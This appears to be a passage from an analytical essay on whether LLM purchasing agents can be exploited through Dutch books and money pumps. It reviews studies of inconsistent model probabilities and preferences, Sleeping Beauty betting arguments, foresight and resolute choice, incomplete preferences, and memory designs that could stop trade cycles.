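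Even GPT-OSS-120B contradicted itself by more than rounding could explain. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, so rounding could account for a profit of at most 0.00005. The model's answers allowed a profit of at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six.

An exploiter also needs the contradictions to last, since a price that changes at random between conversations may have changed again before anyone bets on it. As noted earlier, GPT-OSS-120B's answers to 95 percent of the questions never varied, so averaging five answers per question made it only slightly more consistent. An exploiter could ask this model for its probabilities in one round of conversations and expect most of them to be the same in the next.

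### Questions and wordings that make it worse

Contradictions became more common when the events had more logical connections. For pairs of stocks, Andrews and Sarkar added questions about both at once, such as the chance that each falls in its lowest range, and the guaranteed profit rose by about 0.0024. Adding questions can never lower this profit, because the exploiter can ignore them, so part of the rise could come from having more bets to choose from. To check this, they compared sets of eight tightly connected questions with sets of eight more loosely connected ones, and the tightly connected sets still allowed more profit.

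Wording also affected consistency. The answers became more consistent when the prompt listed how often the past 60 returns had fallen in each range, but considerably less consistent when it gave the model a forecasting procedure that started with counting those same returns. Of the irrelevant notes mentioned earlier, the ones about feeling optimistic and about a gut sense of "around 70%" had the largest effects, and some notes increased the guaranteed profit tenfold.

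In a real trade, the exploiter writes part of the prompt. Andrews and Sarkar used the same note for all 14 questions in a set, but an exploiter could write a hopeful note in one conversation and a frightened one in the next. If the hopeful note raises the agent's probability for an event and the frightened note lowers it, the exploiter could sell tickets to the agent in the first conversation and buy them back in the second. Nobody seems to have measured how much that would add.

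### The same questions in one conversation

GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions shrank to about the size of rounding errors when all 14 questions came in a single prompt. The model could evidently give consistent probabilities for these events. But Andrews and Sarkar had chosen it for closer study because early trials suggested it was particularly consistent, and they didn't run the single-prompt test on any other model.

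Asking about an event and its opposite together made the answers more consistent, as one might expect when the two probabilities only have to add up to 1. But when the events were more loosely connected, asking about them together made the answers less consistent than asking separately.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, made the same comparison with three other models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, and Alibaba's older Qwen 2.5 32B. Their questions were about politics, technology and the economy. They looked for three kinds of contradiction, with ten scenarios for each:

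- An event and its opposite have probabilities that don't add up to 100 percent.
- A harder target has a higher probability than an easier one.
- Two wordings of the same question get different probabilities.

They first asked each question in its own chat. The table shows some of the contradictions they found, with the profit an exploiter could guarantee by trading $1 tickets at the model's prices.

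| Model | One chat | Another chat | Sure profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | A Democrat wins the 2028 U.S. presidential election: 50% | Somebody else wins: 55% | 5¢ |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan by a given date: 35% | It doesn't: 88% | 23¢ |
| Gemma 4 31B | The same: 15% | It doesn't: 80% | 5¢ |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass on a given date: 60% | At least 75%: 80% | 20¢ |
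| Gemini 2.5 Pro | An India–Pakistan conflict kills at least 1,000 people by a given date: 3% | The death toll reaches four figures: 10% | 7¢ |

In the Donbass case, the exploiter buys the 70 percent ticket for 60 cents and sells the 75 percent ticket for 80 cents. If the 75 percent ticket wins, the 70 percent ticket does too, so the payouts cancel and the exploiter keeps the 20 cents. If Russia ends up with 72 percent, only the 70 percent ticket wins, and the exploiter gets another dollar.

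Across separate chats, the models contradicted themselves in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and type of contradiction. Filbry and colleagues then asked the questions one after another in the same chat, which kept the model's earlier answers in its context. The rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 3 percent for Gemma. Qwen also improved but remained less consistent than the other two.

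The figures for separate chats probably overstate the problem. Filbry and colleagues counted any difference, however small, and their setting added some randomness to each answer. A model whose answers wavered between 30 and 35 percent would often fail the rewording test, even if it did not consistently favour one wording. A few of the paired questions also differ in meaning. Qwen gave a 70 percent chance that courts would block certain postal voting rules and a 60 percent chance that courts would strike them down. This counts as a contradiction in the test, but both answers could be right because a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

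Their result still agrees with that of Andrews and Sarkar, who used different models and events and showed that one model's contradictions persisted when they repeated the questions. But both teams studied forecasts, and a model that gives contradictory probabilities for elections may still rank printers consistently.

### Choices that disagree with prices

The experiment on choosing and pricing gambles, mentioned earlier, is closer to trade. The experimenter preregistered the plan before collecting data and made 25,920 separate calls to four models: Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. Each of the 28 pairs of gambles had a safer one, with a good chance of a modest prize, and a riskier one, with a small chance of a larger prize. For each pair, the experimenter asked for a choice in one call and for selling prices in two others.

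The experimenter then calculated how often a choice disagreed with a pair of prices. Let *p* be the share of answers that choose the safer gamble, and *v* the share of price comparisons in which the safer gamble has the higher price, with ties counting as half. The inconsistency rate is

*p*(1 − *v*) + (1 − *p*)*v*.

If a model chooses the safer gamble 80 percent of the time but prices it higher 35 percent of the time, the contradiction rate is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35, or 59 percent. The first term covers cases where the model chooses the safer gamble but prices the riskier one higher, and the second covers the reverse.

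The inconsistency rate was 48.4 percent with the models on their lowest reasoning settings and 30.7 percent on their highest. All four models improved, Claude the most and GPT the least.

Most of the disagreements ran in one direction. A model that flipped a coin for every answer would score 50 percent, close to the first figure, but would produce equal numbers of both kinds of disagreement. On the lowest settings, choosing the safer gamble while pricing the riskier one higher accounted for 38.9 of the 48.4 points, and the reverse for 9.5. On the highest settings, the split was 25.4 to 5.3. People usually contradict themselves in the same direction, like the student who preferred Bet B and asked more for Bet A.

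The experimenter also calculated the least disagreement possible under any matching of choices with prices. This minimum is the gap between *p* and *v*, which is 45 points in the example above. It averaged 34.2 percent on the lowest settings and 27.1 percent on the highest. Because each question had only ten answers, coin flipping alone would produce a minimum of about 16 percent. Chance therefore probably explains some of the measured disagreement, but it can't easily explain all of it.

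The models did much better on eight further pairs in which one gamble was clearly better. They had trouble with pairs in which one gamble had the higher probability of winning and the other had the larger prize. One explanation, borrowed from research on people, is that a question about preference draws attention to the probability of winning, while a question about price draws attention to the size of the prize, because prices and prizes are both amounts of money.

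### From a reversal to a trade chain

An exploiter can build a money pump from a disagreement between an agent's choices and its prices. Suppose the safer gamble is an 80 percent chance of $10 and the riskier one is a 25 percent chance of $32, so both are worth $8 on average. In separate conversations, an agent says it prefers the safer gamble, would sell it for $6, and would sell the riskier one for $9. These answers are invented, but they follow the common pattern in the experiment. The agent starts with the safer gamble, and the exploiter makes three offers before anyone plays either gamble.

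| Conversation | Trade | Agent then holds | Change in cash since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sells the safer gamble for $6 | Neither gamble | +$6 |
| 2 | Buys the riskier gamble for $9 | Riskier gamble | −$3 |
| 3 | Swaps the riskier gamble for the safer one | Safer gamble | −$3 |

The agent's stated price supports the first trade, and its stated choice supports the third. The second trade assumes that the agent would buy the riskier gamble at its own selling price, but the experiment asked only for selling prices. People usually want more to sell something than they would pay to buy it, and a model might behave the same way. If this agent would pay no more than $5 for the riskier gamble, the three trades would leave it a dollar richer. The exploiter makes money only if the agent will pay more than $6.

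Every version of this chain has the same weakness. The exploiter has to sell the agent something to get any money out of it, but nobody has asked for the agent's buying prices. An experimenter could do so in further conversations. Until then, the results show that stated choices conflict with stated selling prices, but not how much of that conflict an exploiter could turn into money.

### Random noise or a lasting pattern

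A model might have one ranking but make mistakes in applying it. Its answers would then sometimes form a cycle, but a different one each time, so an exploiter could not rely on any particular cycle.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* covers seven open-weight models and four kinds of comparison. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two U.S. cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, which make 1,225 pairs. The researchers presented every pair many times, in both orders and with four versions of the instructions, and required the models to pick one of the two.

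Their test checks for strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time. If it has a single ranking with the same kind of random error on every item, it should pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time, because A and C are further apart than either of the other pairs. A rate of 60 percent would violate the condition, even though the model still favours A over C and there is no cycle.

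Some violations will occur by chance in a limited sample. To allow for this, the researchers scored each item by how often it won overall, then fitted a curve that predicts the probability of each choice from the gap between the two items' scores. They used the curve to simulate 1,000 sets of answers from a model with one noisy ranking. The real violations were larger than the simulated ones for nearly every combination of model and task. This held when they analysed each order and each version of the instructions separately, so neither could explain the result.

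The size of the effect varied widely. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, the average shortfall from the condition was almost the same as in the simulations. For OLMo 3 7B on the runaway car, it was about nine percentage points larger than in the simulations. GPT-OSS 20B's choices about the car included a full cycle. It chose to have the car hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

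The proposed explanation is that a model contains several rankings, each internally consistent, and that a different one can determine each answer. Goldstein reached a similar view by argument. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for instance, seems to place Denver third among the 50 cities in rankings with about 40 percent of the weight, and 41st in its main ranking. Groups of three cities that included Denver violated the condition more than twice as often as the average group.

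Several rankings can't explain all of the results, however. Gemma 4 31B's choices about the car failed the test for a single noisy ranking, yet the statistical model that allows several rankings needed only one to describe them. According to the paper, errors correlated across comparisons could produce similar patterns. For example, a language model might choose more consistently between two doctors than between a doctor and a child, because the doctors are easier to compare.

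The test is good evidence that models' inconsistencies are more than noise around one ranking. But with the 70, 80 and 60 percent model above, one of the three trades, C for A, would still go against the model's usual preference, so an exploiter would have to keep repeating that offer. A stable money pump needs a full cycle like GPT-OSS 20B's, and the average shortfall doesn't measure how many such cycles there are.

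### Models that rank consistently

When the options are simple investments, full cycles seem to be rare. Buchanan and Foster described each investment by two numbers, an expected return between 2 and 18 percent and a standard deviation between 10 and 55 percent. The lowest transitivity score in their experiment was 85.7 percent, well above the 50 percent that coin flips would produce. The models never favoured an investment with both a lower return and a higher risk than the alternative.

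These scores may understate how vulnerable the models are to a money pump, because they leave out the effect of option order. That effect can be strong. When both options were the same investment under two labels, several models put nearly all their probability on one label. The researchers see no economic harm in this, since the model gets the same investment either way, but an exploiter who charges for swaps could use it. If an agent is almost indifferent between A and B and tends to pick whichever comes first, the exploiter can list B first when the agent has A, and A first when it has B. The agent would pay for each swap as long as its bias toward the first option outweighs the fee. This could work even if neither conversation revealed a real preference between A and B.

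*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) also found mostly consistent choices when it gave ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 a series of choice experiments designed to test transitivity in people. All the violations occurred in the Chat and Instruct versions, which developers have trained further to hold conversations and follow instructions. These are the versions that a firm would normally use as agents. However, the Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 were among the most consistent in Buchanan and Foster's experiment, at 99.4 and 100 percent.

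Andrews reviews similar evidence about spending from Chen and colleagues (2023), who had GPT-3.5 divide budgets between two goods at varying prices. They scored its choices with an index that equals 1 when no purchases contradict each other. The average was above 0.997 in all four areas they tested, higher than for people in comparable experiments. Roughly speaking, ignoring differences of 0.3 percent of the budget would make such choices consistent. Andrews points out that using only two goods and a limited number of budgets leaves few opportunities for a contradiction to appear. Purchasing agents also normally have a specialist role, and he cites work by Wen (2025) in which giving models such a role, for example "biotechnology expert", made their spending substantially less consistent.

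These findings don't really conflict with the evidence of inconsistency. Strong stochastic transitivity is a stricter standard than the absence of cycles, so a model can violate it without having cyclic preferences. The tasks also differ. An investment described by two numbers is easy to score with a formula, and a model that uses the same formula in every session can't produce a cycle. Jokes and moral dilemmas have no such formula. Printers compared on price, speed and reliability probably fall in between.

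### Whether any model has accepted the trades

All the results so far come from answers to questions. Dragonevskiy calls Andrews and Sarkar's Dutch books "a measurement only", and Andrews and Sarkar agree that the forecasts they studied can't be traded.

The chapter by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper that Andrews cites on money pumps is the work most likely to contain real trades. Andrews and Sarkar mention it among proposals for repairing such weaknesses. Neither description makes clear whether a model accepted any trades or whether the questions came in separate sessions. One can construct a money pump on paper from stated preferences, without any trades, just as Andrews and Sarkar construct Dutch books from stated probabilities. No known published experiment shows an agent accepting a complete chain of trades with each offer made in a fresh conversation.

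Stated answers may not predict what an agent would do. The gamble experiment shows that two ways of asking about the same items can produce opposite rankings, and a real offer is a third way of asking. An agent with somebody else's money might refuse any swap it doesn't need, in which case its preference cycles would cost nothing. Or, like Claudius in its shop, it might agree to deals that its stated preferences wouldn't predict.

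*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) showed models several of their own choices side by side and asked whether they wanted to remove the cycles among them. An instance in the trade chain never has this information. Even if a model agreed to remove a cycle, its weights would stay the same, so the next conversation would begin with the old preferences.

These measurements suggest that an exploiter would probably have more success selling an agent tickets on future events than swapping its printers. Probabilities clashed in most of Filbry and colleagues' scenarios, whereas cycles among investments were uncommon. The bets would also need fewer assumptions than the gamble trades, since a probability is supposed to give a fair price for both buying and selling. But most firms don't let their purchasing agents bet on elections, and an agent that quotes a probability of 60 percent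 may still decline to pay 60 cents for the ticket.

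## Is the loss due to forgetting or to inconsistency?

Suppose an experimenter makes the three printer offers in three fresh conversations and the agent accepts them all. The firm then has printer A again and $97. The agent's preferences may form a cycle, but a critic can also blame the loss on each instance's lack of information about the other conversations.

This objection matters because, as Rabinowicz explains in *Money Pump with Foresight*, an argument that someone's preferences are irrational has to show that they do badly by their own standards, given the information they have. He therefore requires the agent to know at least as much as the exploiter, including the exploiter's plan. Under this requirement the trade chain looks unfair, because on Wednesday the exploiter knows that the firm owned A on Monday, but the instance doesn't.

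### Fair bets for someone who forgets

Philosophers have used the Sleeping Beauty problem to work out what a fair bet is for a forgetful person. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after giving her a drug that makes her forget the first waking. When she wakes up, she can't tell which day it is. How likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads? Halfers say one half, because the coin is fair and she already knew she would wake up. Thirders say one third, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, a third of her wakings would follow heads.

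Hitchcock (2004) defended one third with a Dutch book in *Beauty and the Bets*. On Sunday, a bookmaker sells Beauty a $15 ticket that pays $30 if the coin lands tails. Each time she wakes up, he sells her a $10 ticket that pays $20 if the coin landed heads. A halfer considers all these prices fair.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's ticket | −$15 | +$15 |
| Monday's ticket | +$10 | −$10 |
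| Tuesday's ticket | none | −$10 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

The bookmaker needs no information that Beauty lacks. He makes the same offer at every waking, so he could take the memory-erasing drug too. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) contrasts this with bets that Hitchcock described. On Sunday, a thirder pays $15 for a ticket that pays $30 on heads. On Monday, she pays $20 for a ticket that pays $30 on tails, which is fair by her new probability of two thirds. She has spent $35 and will get back $30 whichever way the coin lands.

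These bets are unfair because the bookmaker has to know that it is Monday. If he offered Beauty the $20 ticket at every waking, she would buy it twice after tails and come out $5 ahead. If she knew that he offered it only on Mondays, she could infer the day from the offer. She would then go back to a probability of one half and refuse to pay $20 for a ticket worth $15. The bets are still unfair if the bookmaker doesn't know the day but somebody else keeps him out of the room on Tuesday. Under Conitzer's condition, no part of the process by which offers reach Beauty may use information that she doesn't have.

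Beauty's forgetting makes the scheme possible, but whether she loses depends on how she values the tickets. Halfers and thirders forget equally, yet Hitchcock's first set of bets can make only a halfer lose. A thirder gives heads a probability of 1/3 when she wakes, so she values a ticket that pays $20 on heads at $6.67 and won't buy it for $10. A halfer gives heads a probability of 1/2, so the same ticket seems to her to be worth $10. She can still avoid the loss if she takes into account that she will buy the ticket twice after tails, because she would then refuse an even chance of winning $10 or losing $20.

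### A supplier who forgets too

The printer trades can meet Conitzer's condition. Suppose the supplier keeps no notes and follows a fixed rule. They ask the firm which printer it has, then offer C to an owner of A, B to an owner of C, and A to an owner of B, always for $1. The supplier needs to know only which printer the firm has now, which is also in the instance's prompt, and the prompt can include the rule too. An agent that has cyclic preferences and judges each offer on its own merits will still pay $3 per round, even though neither side knows how many rounds there have been.

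Conitzer also applies the condition to two people with a joint account, which is closer to the case of several instances buying for one firm. Two Beauties, White and Black, are psychological twins who both want as much money as possible in the account. The chance is one in four that only White will wake up, one in four that only Black will, and one in two that both will. On Sunday they pay $20 for a ticket that pays $42 if only one of them wakes up. Each twin who wakes up can then pay $24 for a ticket that pays $33 if both woke up. If they buy every ticket offered, they lose $2 in all three cases. Two bookmakers who also share an account can sell these tickets without knowing more than the twins.

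A twin who wakes up believes there is a two-thirds chance that the other is awake, so her ticket is worth only $22 to her and she should refuse to pay $24 for it. But if she follows evidential decision theory, she treats her own choice as evidence about her twin's. The account gains $18 if both are awake and buy, and loses $24 if she alone is awake and buys. She therefore calculates an average gain of 2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24, or $4, and buys. Conitzer considers this a serious problem for evidential decision theory, although he is less sure that a loss by two agents shows irrationality.

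Some bets can exploit a pair of psychological twins even though neither twin has forgotten anything and both want the same thing. Instances of one model are very close to being psychological twins, so they might also lose money on such bets if each reasons that the others will choose as it does.

### Why a fixed ranking is safe

*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) lists conditions under which a thirder who judges each bet by its own effects is safe from Dutch books. She must know in advance which bets she will face, her bets must not affect her later wakings or the outcomes of other bets, and she must get the same bet in any two situations she can't tell apart. The trade chain breaks the second condition because each swap changes what the firm owns and therefore what the next instance sees. Trades therefore need a separate proof, and the earlier argument about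 three $1 swaps extends to chains of any length and any prices.

Suppose every instance uses the same fixed dollar values *v* and pays a price *e* to swap X for Y only when *v*(Y) − *v*(X) > *e*. Let *x*₀, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ be the items in any chain of *n* swaps that returns to its starting item, so that *x*ₙ = *x*₀.

1. The agent accepted each swap, so *v*(*x*ᵢ) − *v*(*x*ᵢ₋₁) > *e*ᵢ every time.
2. Adding these up, the total gain in value is greater than the total price, *e*₁ + … + *e*ₙ.
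3. Every item's value appears in the total gain once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total gain is zero.
4. The total price is therefore less than zero, which means that the agent has made money.

Suppose A is worth $200 to the agent and B is worth $203. The agent will pay $1 to swap A for B. To get the agent to swap back, an exploiter would have to pay it more than $3, and so would lose more than $2 over the two trades.

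The proof doesn't depend on what the agent remembers, because each decision uses only the item it has, the item on offer and the price, all of which are in the prompt. It doesn't depend on what the exploiter knows either. An exploiter with complete notes might sell this agent a defective printer, but can't make money by leading it around a cycle. Forgetting alone therefore doesn't make an agent with a fixed ranking vulnerable to this pump.

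Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves a related result that doesn't need dollar values. It assumes only that no cycle in the agent's preferences contains a strict preference. When outcomes are certain, no series of trades can force a sure loss on such an agent, even if the agent treats every choice as its last.

A completed trade chain therefore proves that the instances were not all applying one fixed set of values correctly, even if the exploiter knew more than the agent. Their preferences may form a cycle or change with the wording of the offer. The instances may also make mistakes, which an exploiter can use by repeating refused offers until an instance accepts.

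### When values change

A sensible agent's values may change. Suppose the firm's needs change overnight, so that B is worth $3 more than A on Monday and $2 less on Tuesday. A supplier can charge almost $3 to swap A for B on Monday and almost $2 to swap back on Tuesday. With two items, the most anyone can collect from a swap and its reversal is the change in the difference between their values, here $5. The firm hasn't been inconsistent, because it wanted different things on different days. The same loss could occur if a developer replaced the model on Monday night with a version that ranked printers differently.

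New information can have the same effect. If Tuesday's instance reads that B jams constantly, it may reasonably pay to get A back.

Wealth and other possessions cause less trouble. A firm with $97 may be less willing to pay for speed than a firm with $100, and a printer is worth more to a firm that already has toner for it, so no printer has a single fixed value. But the agent can rank complete situations, each made up of everything the firm owns and its bank balance, and accept only trades that lead to a higher-ranked situation. A series of such trades can't take the firm from A and $100 to A and $97 with everything else the same, because the second situation ranks lower.

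This solution requires each instance to see the full current inventory and balance, but not the earlier conversations. If the harness lists the toner on Monday but leaves it out on Tuesday, the instances may value the printers differently.

*Sleeping Kelly* (Abramowitz, 2025) examines an agent, Beauty, who doesn't know how much money she has when she wakes up, so she can only bet a share of it. Abramowitz assumes that she accepts a bet only if it would make her wealth grow over many repetitions, and proves that a thirder is then safe from Dutch books. The proof resembles the one for printers, except that it multiplies changes in wealth instead of adding gains in value.

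A halfer can still lose. She would accept a Sunday bet that doubles her wealth on tails and reduces it by slightly more than a third on heads. On waking, she would accept a bet that increases it by half on heads and reduces it by slightly less than a third on tails. After heads, she has slightly less than she started with. After tails, she has about 2 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 89 percent, because she has made and lost the waking bet twice.

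### Foresight

An agent with cyclic preferences has no fixed ranking to rely on, but it could protect itself by predicting its own later choices before accepting an offer. The usual method is backward induction, which starts from the last offer. In the printer chain, the agent would pay for A at the third offer. Accepting B at the second offer would therefore leave it with A and $97, and it prefers to stop with C and $99. So if it accepts C at the first offer, it will keep C, having paid a dollar for a printer it prefers to the one it had.

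This reasoning doesn't require any memory of earlier trades. Tuesday's instance could do it with the supplier's price list and a note that this is the second offer of three. But the reasoning starts from the last offer, so the instance needs to know when the offers will stop, and it can't work that out if it can't tell Monday from Thursday.

Rabinowicz found that foresight fails if the exploiter is persistent and repeats every offer that the agent refuses. Suppose there will be three offers. The agent expects to accept the last one, whatever it is, because nothing comes after it. By the same reasoning, it expects to accept the one before. Refusing an offer therefore only reduces the number of trades by one. At each offer, accepting leads to A and $97, while refusing leads to B and $98. The agent prefers the first outcome, so it accepts every time. Rabinowicz proved that this happens however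 many rounds the exploiter has planned.

One objection to backward induction is that it expects agents to trust their own future rationality even after they have made an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this with a scheme in which accepting any offer ends the dealings. The agent has A, and the exploiter announces three offers:

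1. Pay $1 to keep A and hear no more offers.
2. If the agent refuses, swap A for B.
3. If the agent refuses again, swap A for C.

The agent would take C at the third offer, because it prefers C to A. It would therefore take B at the second offer, because it prefers B to C. So at the first offer it is choosing between ending up with B and paying a dollar to keep A, the printer it already had. It prefers to pay the dollar. By adding more offers with prices that differ by a cent, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz get such an agent to pay over a million dollars at the start.

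In this scheme the agent loses its money at the first offer, before it has anything to forget and after the exploiter has told it everything. An experimenter could run the scheme in a single conversation, and if the agent paid, the loss could not be due to forgetting or to the exploiter knowing more. However, the scheme works only on agents with foresight. A short-sighted agent with the same preferences would refuse to pay, refuse B, and get C for free.

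### Sticking to a plan

The agent could instead be a resolute chooser, as the philosopher Edward McClennen recommended, and keep to a plan such as refusing every offer. Rabinowicz agrees that this defeats even a persistent exploiter, as long as the agent considers at least one possible outcome worth choosing.

Tuesday's instance can't follow a plan that Monday's instance made unless somebody passes it on. In fresh conversations, the plan has to be in the weights or in every prompt. Some plans then work without any history, such as "swap A for C and refuse everything else", which depends only on what the firm has now.

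Gustafsson doesn't think resolute choice can rescue cyclic preferences. He relies on a principle called Decision-Tree Separability, according to which the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. He considers several ways in which a plan might influence a later choice, and objects to each:

- The agent might follow the plan although, all things considered, it would now rather not. Gustafsson thinks that choosing against your own preference in this way is irrational.
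- Adopting the plan might change the agent's preferences. But if it has to give up its original preferences to avoid a loss, that suggests there was something wrong with them.
- Adopting the plan might make it impossible to do anything else. The agent then had an extra option that wasn't in the original problem.
- The agent might simply care about keeping to its plan or about not losing to an exploiter. Gustafsson replies that once A is gone, the chance to have kept it for free is a sunk cost.

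Rabinowicz rejects the third objection because a resolute agent still makes a real choice at every step and could abandon its plan. But he regards resoluteness as an ability that people have to different degrees, and he doesn't think rationality requires it.

How much forgetting matters depends partly on whether Gustafsson's principle of Decision-Tree Separability is true. On Wednesday, the agent can either keep B and $98 or trade and have A and $97. An agent that remembered Monday would have the same two options and the same preference between them. If the principle is true, that agent should make the same trade, so the agent without memory loses very little by forgetting. On this view, the history should change the decision only if it is evidence about the future, for example that the supplier will be back on Thursday. Someone who rejects the principle can say that the history also gives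 the agent a reason to refuse, which forgetting takes away.

### Refusing the trade that closes the cycle

Most people would probably defend themselves more simply, by refusing to buy back something they had just given up. Wednesday's instance would then keep B and $98. But it can do this only if it knows that the firm started with A, and a fresh conversation doesn't contain that information. Under Gustafsson's principle, this defence also gives weight to a sunk cost, because the agent refuses a swap it would otherwise prefer.

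| Protection | What the instance needs to know | Available in a fresh conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed ranking | Holdings, balance and the current offer | Yes |
| Foresight | The later offers and when they end | Yes, if the prompt includes them, but it fails against a persistent exploiter |
| Sticking to a plan | The plan | Yes, if the plan is in the weights or the prompt |
| Refusing to close the cycle | What the firm had at the start | No |

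### Incomplete preferences

So far, the agent has had a preference between any two printers, but preferences can also be incomplete. Suppose the agent can't compare a fast printer, A, with a quiet one, B. An indifferent agent would take whichever printer came with an extra dollar, but this agent would still have no preference. If A-minus is printer A with a dollar less, the agent prefers A to A-minus but has no preference between B and either of them.

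On Monday, a supplier offers to swap the agent's A for B at no charge. On Tuesday, the supplier offers A back in exchange for B and $1. The agent has no preference against either swap. If it accepts both, it ends up with A-minus, and the firm has paid a dollar to get its own printer back, although the agent's preferences contain no cycle. The proof about fixed values doesn't cover this case, because no set of dollar values could represent these preferences. But the agent could just as well have refused either swap, so the exploiter can't rely on the profit.

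The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that would let people shut them down. Critics objected that such systems would make choices that leave them worse off. Thornley responds with the rule that an agent should never choose an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. The agent turned down A when it took B on Monday, so on Tuesday it keeps B instead of switching to A-minus, which is worse than A. The rule doesn't make the agent act against its preferences, because it never preferred A-minus to B.

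Petersen's version, called Dynamic Strong Maximality, has two steps. The agent first eliminates any plan that is worse than another plan it can still follow, along with any plan it considers exactly as good as an eliminated one. Among the remaining plans, it then avoids those that were worse than an available alternative at an earlier stage. On Tuesday, keeping B and taking A-minus both pass the first step. The second step rules out A-minus, because the agent could have kept A on Monday. Petersen proves that an agent that follows this rule and knows which choices lie ahead never carries out a plan that was worse than another it could have followed. For agents that don't foresee later offers, Petersen extends the rule so that they also consider better options they knew about earlier.

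Both rules require the agent to know what it has turned down. The prompt for Tuesday's instance lists printer B, $100 and an offer to trade B and $1 for A. It doesn't show that the firm owned A on Monday and could have kept it for free. In this case forgetting does make the difference, because an agent that remembered Monday would keep the dollar that a forgetful agent with the same preferences and rule may lose.

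Gustafsson wouldn't accept either rule as a requirement of rationality. By Tuesday A is no longer available, and nothing about the two remaining options gives the agent a reason to choose B. He thinks the mistake was accepting Monday's swap, which might lead to A-minus and couldn't lead to anything the agent preferred to A. An instance without memory could avoid this mistake if it knew that Tuesday's offer was coming. But Gustafsson also describes a longer series of offers in which even an agent this cautious pays at the first step.

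Remembering may also cause a problem for Thornley's project. In a comment on Petersen's article, John Wentworth objects that once an agent has chosen a plan, it will behave as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. After taking B, for example, it will always refuse A-minus, as if it ranked B higher. Petersen replies that what matters is which plans were acceptable at the start, and proves that some options will remain open however many choices the agent faces. An instance in a new conversation has the same incomplete preferences as earlier instances, so Wentworth's problem doesn't arise, but the firm can lose the dollar.

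A forgetful agent can protect itself by swapping only when it strictly prefers what it would get. It would then refuse B on Monday. No series of such swaps can lead from A to A-minus unless the agent's strict preferences form a cycle. But this policy can make the agent miss a bargain. Suppose the supplier will give A and $5 to anyone who trades in B, but offers nothing better than B to owners of A. An agent that remembers could take B, knowing that it would later refuse anything worse than A, and then trade B for A and $5. An agent following the policy would keep A and miss the $5.

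## What changes when the agent is given memory

With persistent memory, Wednesday's instance could find out that the firm owned printer A on Monday. The survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) names long-term consistency as the main early reason for adding memory to agents. But different kinds of memory store different information, and an agent that has the relevant facts may still pay to get A back.

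### Five kinds of memory on the same trade chain

As before, the supplier offers C for A on Monday, B for C on Tuesday, and A for B on Wednesday, each time for an extra $1. The cycle is easiest to notice at the third trade, when the supplier offers the printer that the firm gave up on Monday.

An agent could also notice the money pump at the second trade. Tuesday's offer involves only B and C, but if the agent knows that the firm had A on Monday, it can also compare B with A, and it prefers A. The swap would leave the firm with $2 less and a printer the agent considers worse than the one the firm started with. Thornley's rule about options already turned down would make the agent keep C, but nothing in the offer prompts it to compare B with A.

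| Memory | Earliest trade at which the agent could notice | What it has to work out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Second | Which messages describe completed trades, and that it prefers A to B | Grows with every conversation |
| Ledger of trades | Second | That it prefers A to B | One line per trade, and software to write it |
| Written summary | Second if the summary mentions A, otherwise never | Whether the summary left anything out | A model call for each summary |
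| Notes found by search | Second if the search finds Monday's trade | Whether the search missed anything | An index, and a search in each conversation |
| Stored rule, such as a ranking | It doesn't need to notice | How the rule applies to the offer | One line, and somebody's time to choose and update the rule |

A summary such as "the firm upgraded its printer twice this week for a small fee" would be accurate but wouldn't help the agent detect the money pump. A search on Wednesday might return Tuesday's trade, which also involved printer B, but miss Monday's. After a year of small swaps, dozens of notes would look almost the same.

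An agent that follows a stored ranking of the printers stops the chain of swaps even with no record of past swaps. If the ranking is A, B, C, the agent refuses the first swap. If it is B, C, A, the agent pays for C and then for B but won't go back to A, so the firm has spent $2 to get the highest-ranked printer.

Rereading full transcripts takes more tokens than rereading a ledger, and the difference grows quickly with the number of trades. If each conversation takes 500 tokens and each ledger line takes 20, an agent that rereads all its earlier records before each of 100 trades will read about 2.5 million tokens of transcripts, compared with about 99,000 tokens of ledger.

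Agents often do well with much less than the full history. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for short programs that update a small record after each step and discard the rest. This cut the model's average input by up to 71 percent in text-based household tasks and up to 57 percent in text-based science tasks, with no detectable drop in success rate. However, each record covered a single task, and a purchasing ledger would have to last for months.

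### A list of items already given up

An even shorter record would stop the simple cycle. The firm could list the printers it has traded away and tell the agent to refuse anything on the list. By Wednesday the list contains A and C, so the agent refuses A. This works for a chain of any length, because a cycle has to end with something the firm gave up earlier.

The firm still has B and $98, which the agent considers worse than A and $100. The list limits the loss but doesn't prevent it. With three printers, the exploiter can collect at most two payments, and with ten printers at most nine.

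The list also blocks sensible trades. Suppose the firm swaps A for a quieter printer because its office is small, and then moves to a building with a separate print room. A may now be the best choice, but the agent will refuse it. It would even refuse to buy A back for $180 after selling it for $200.

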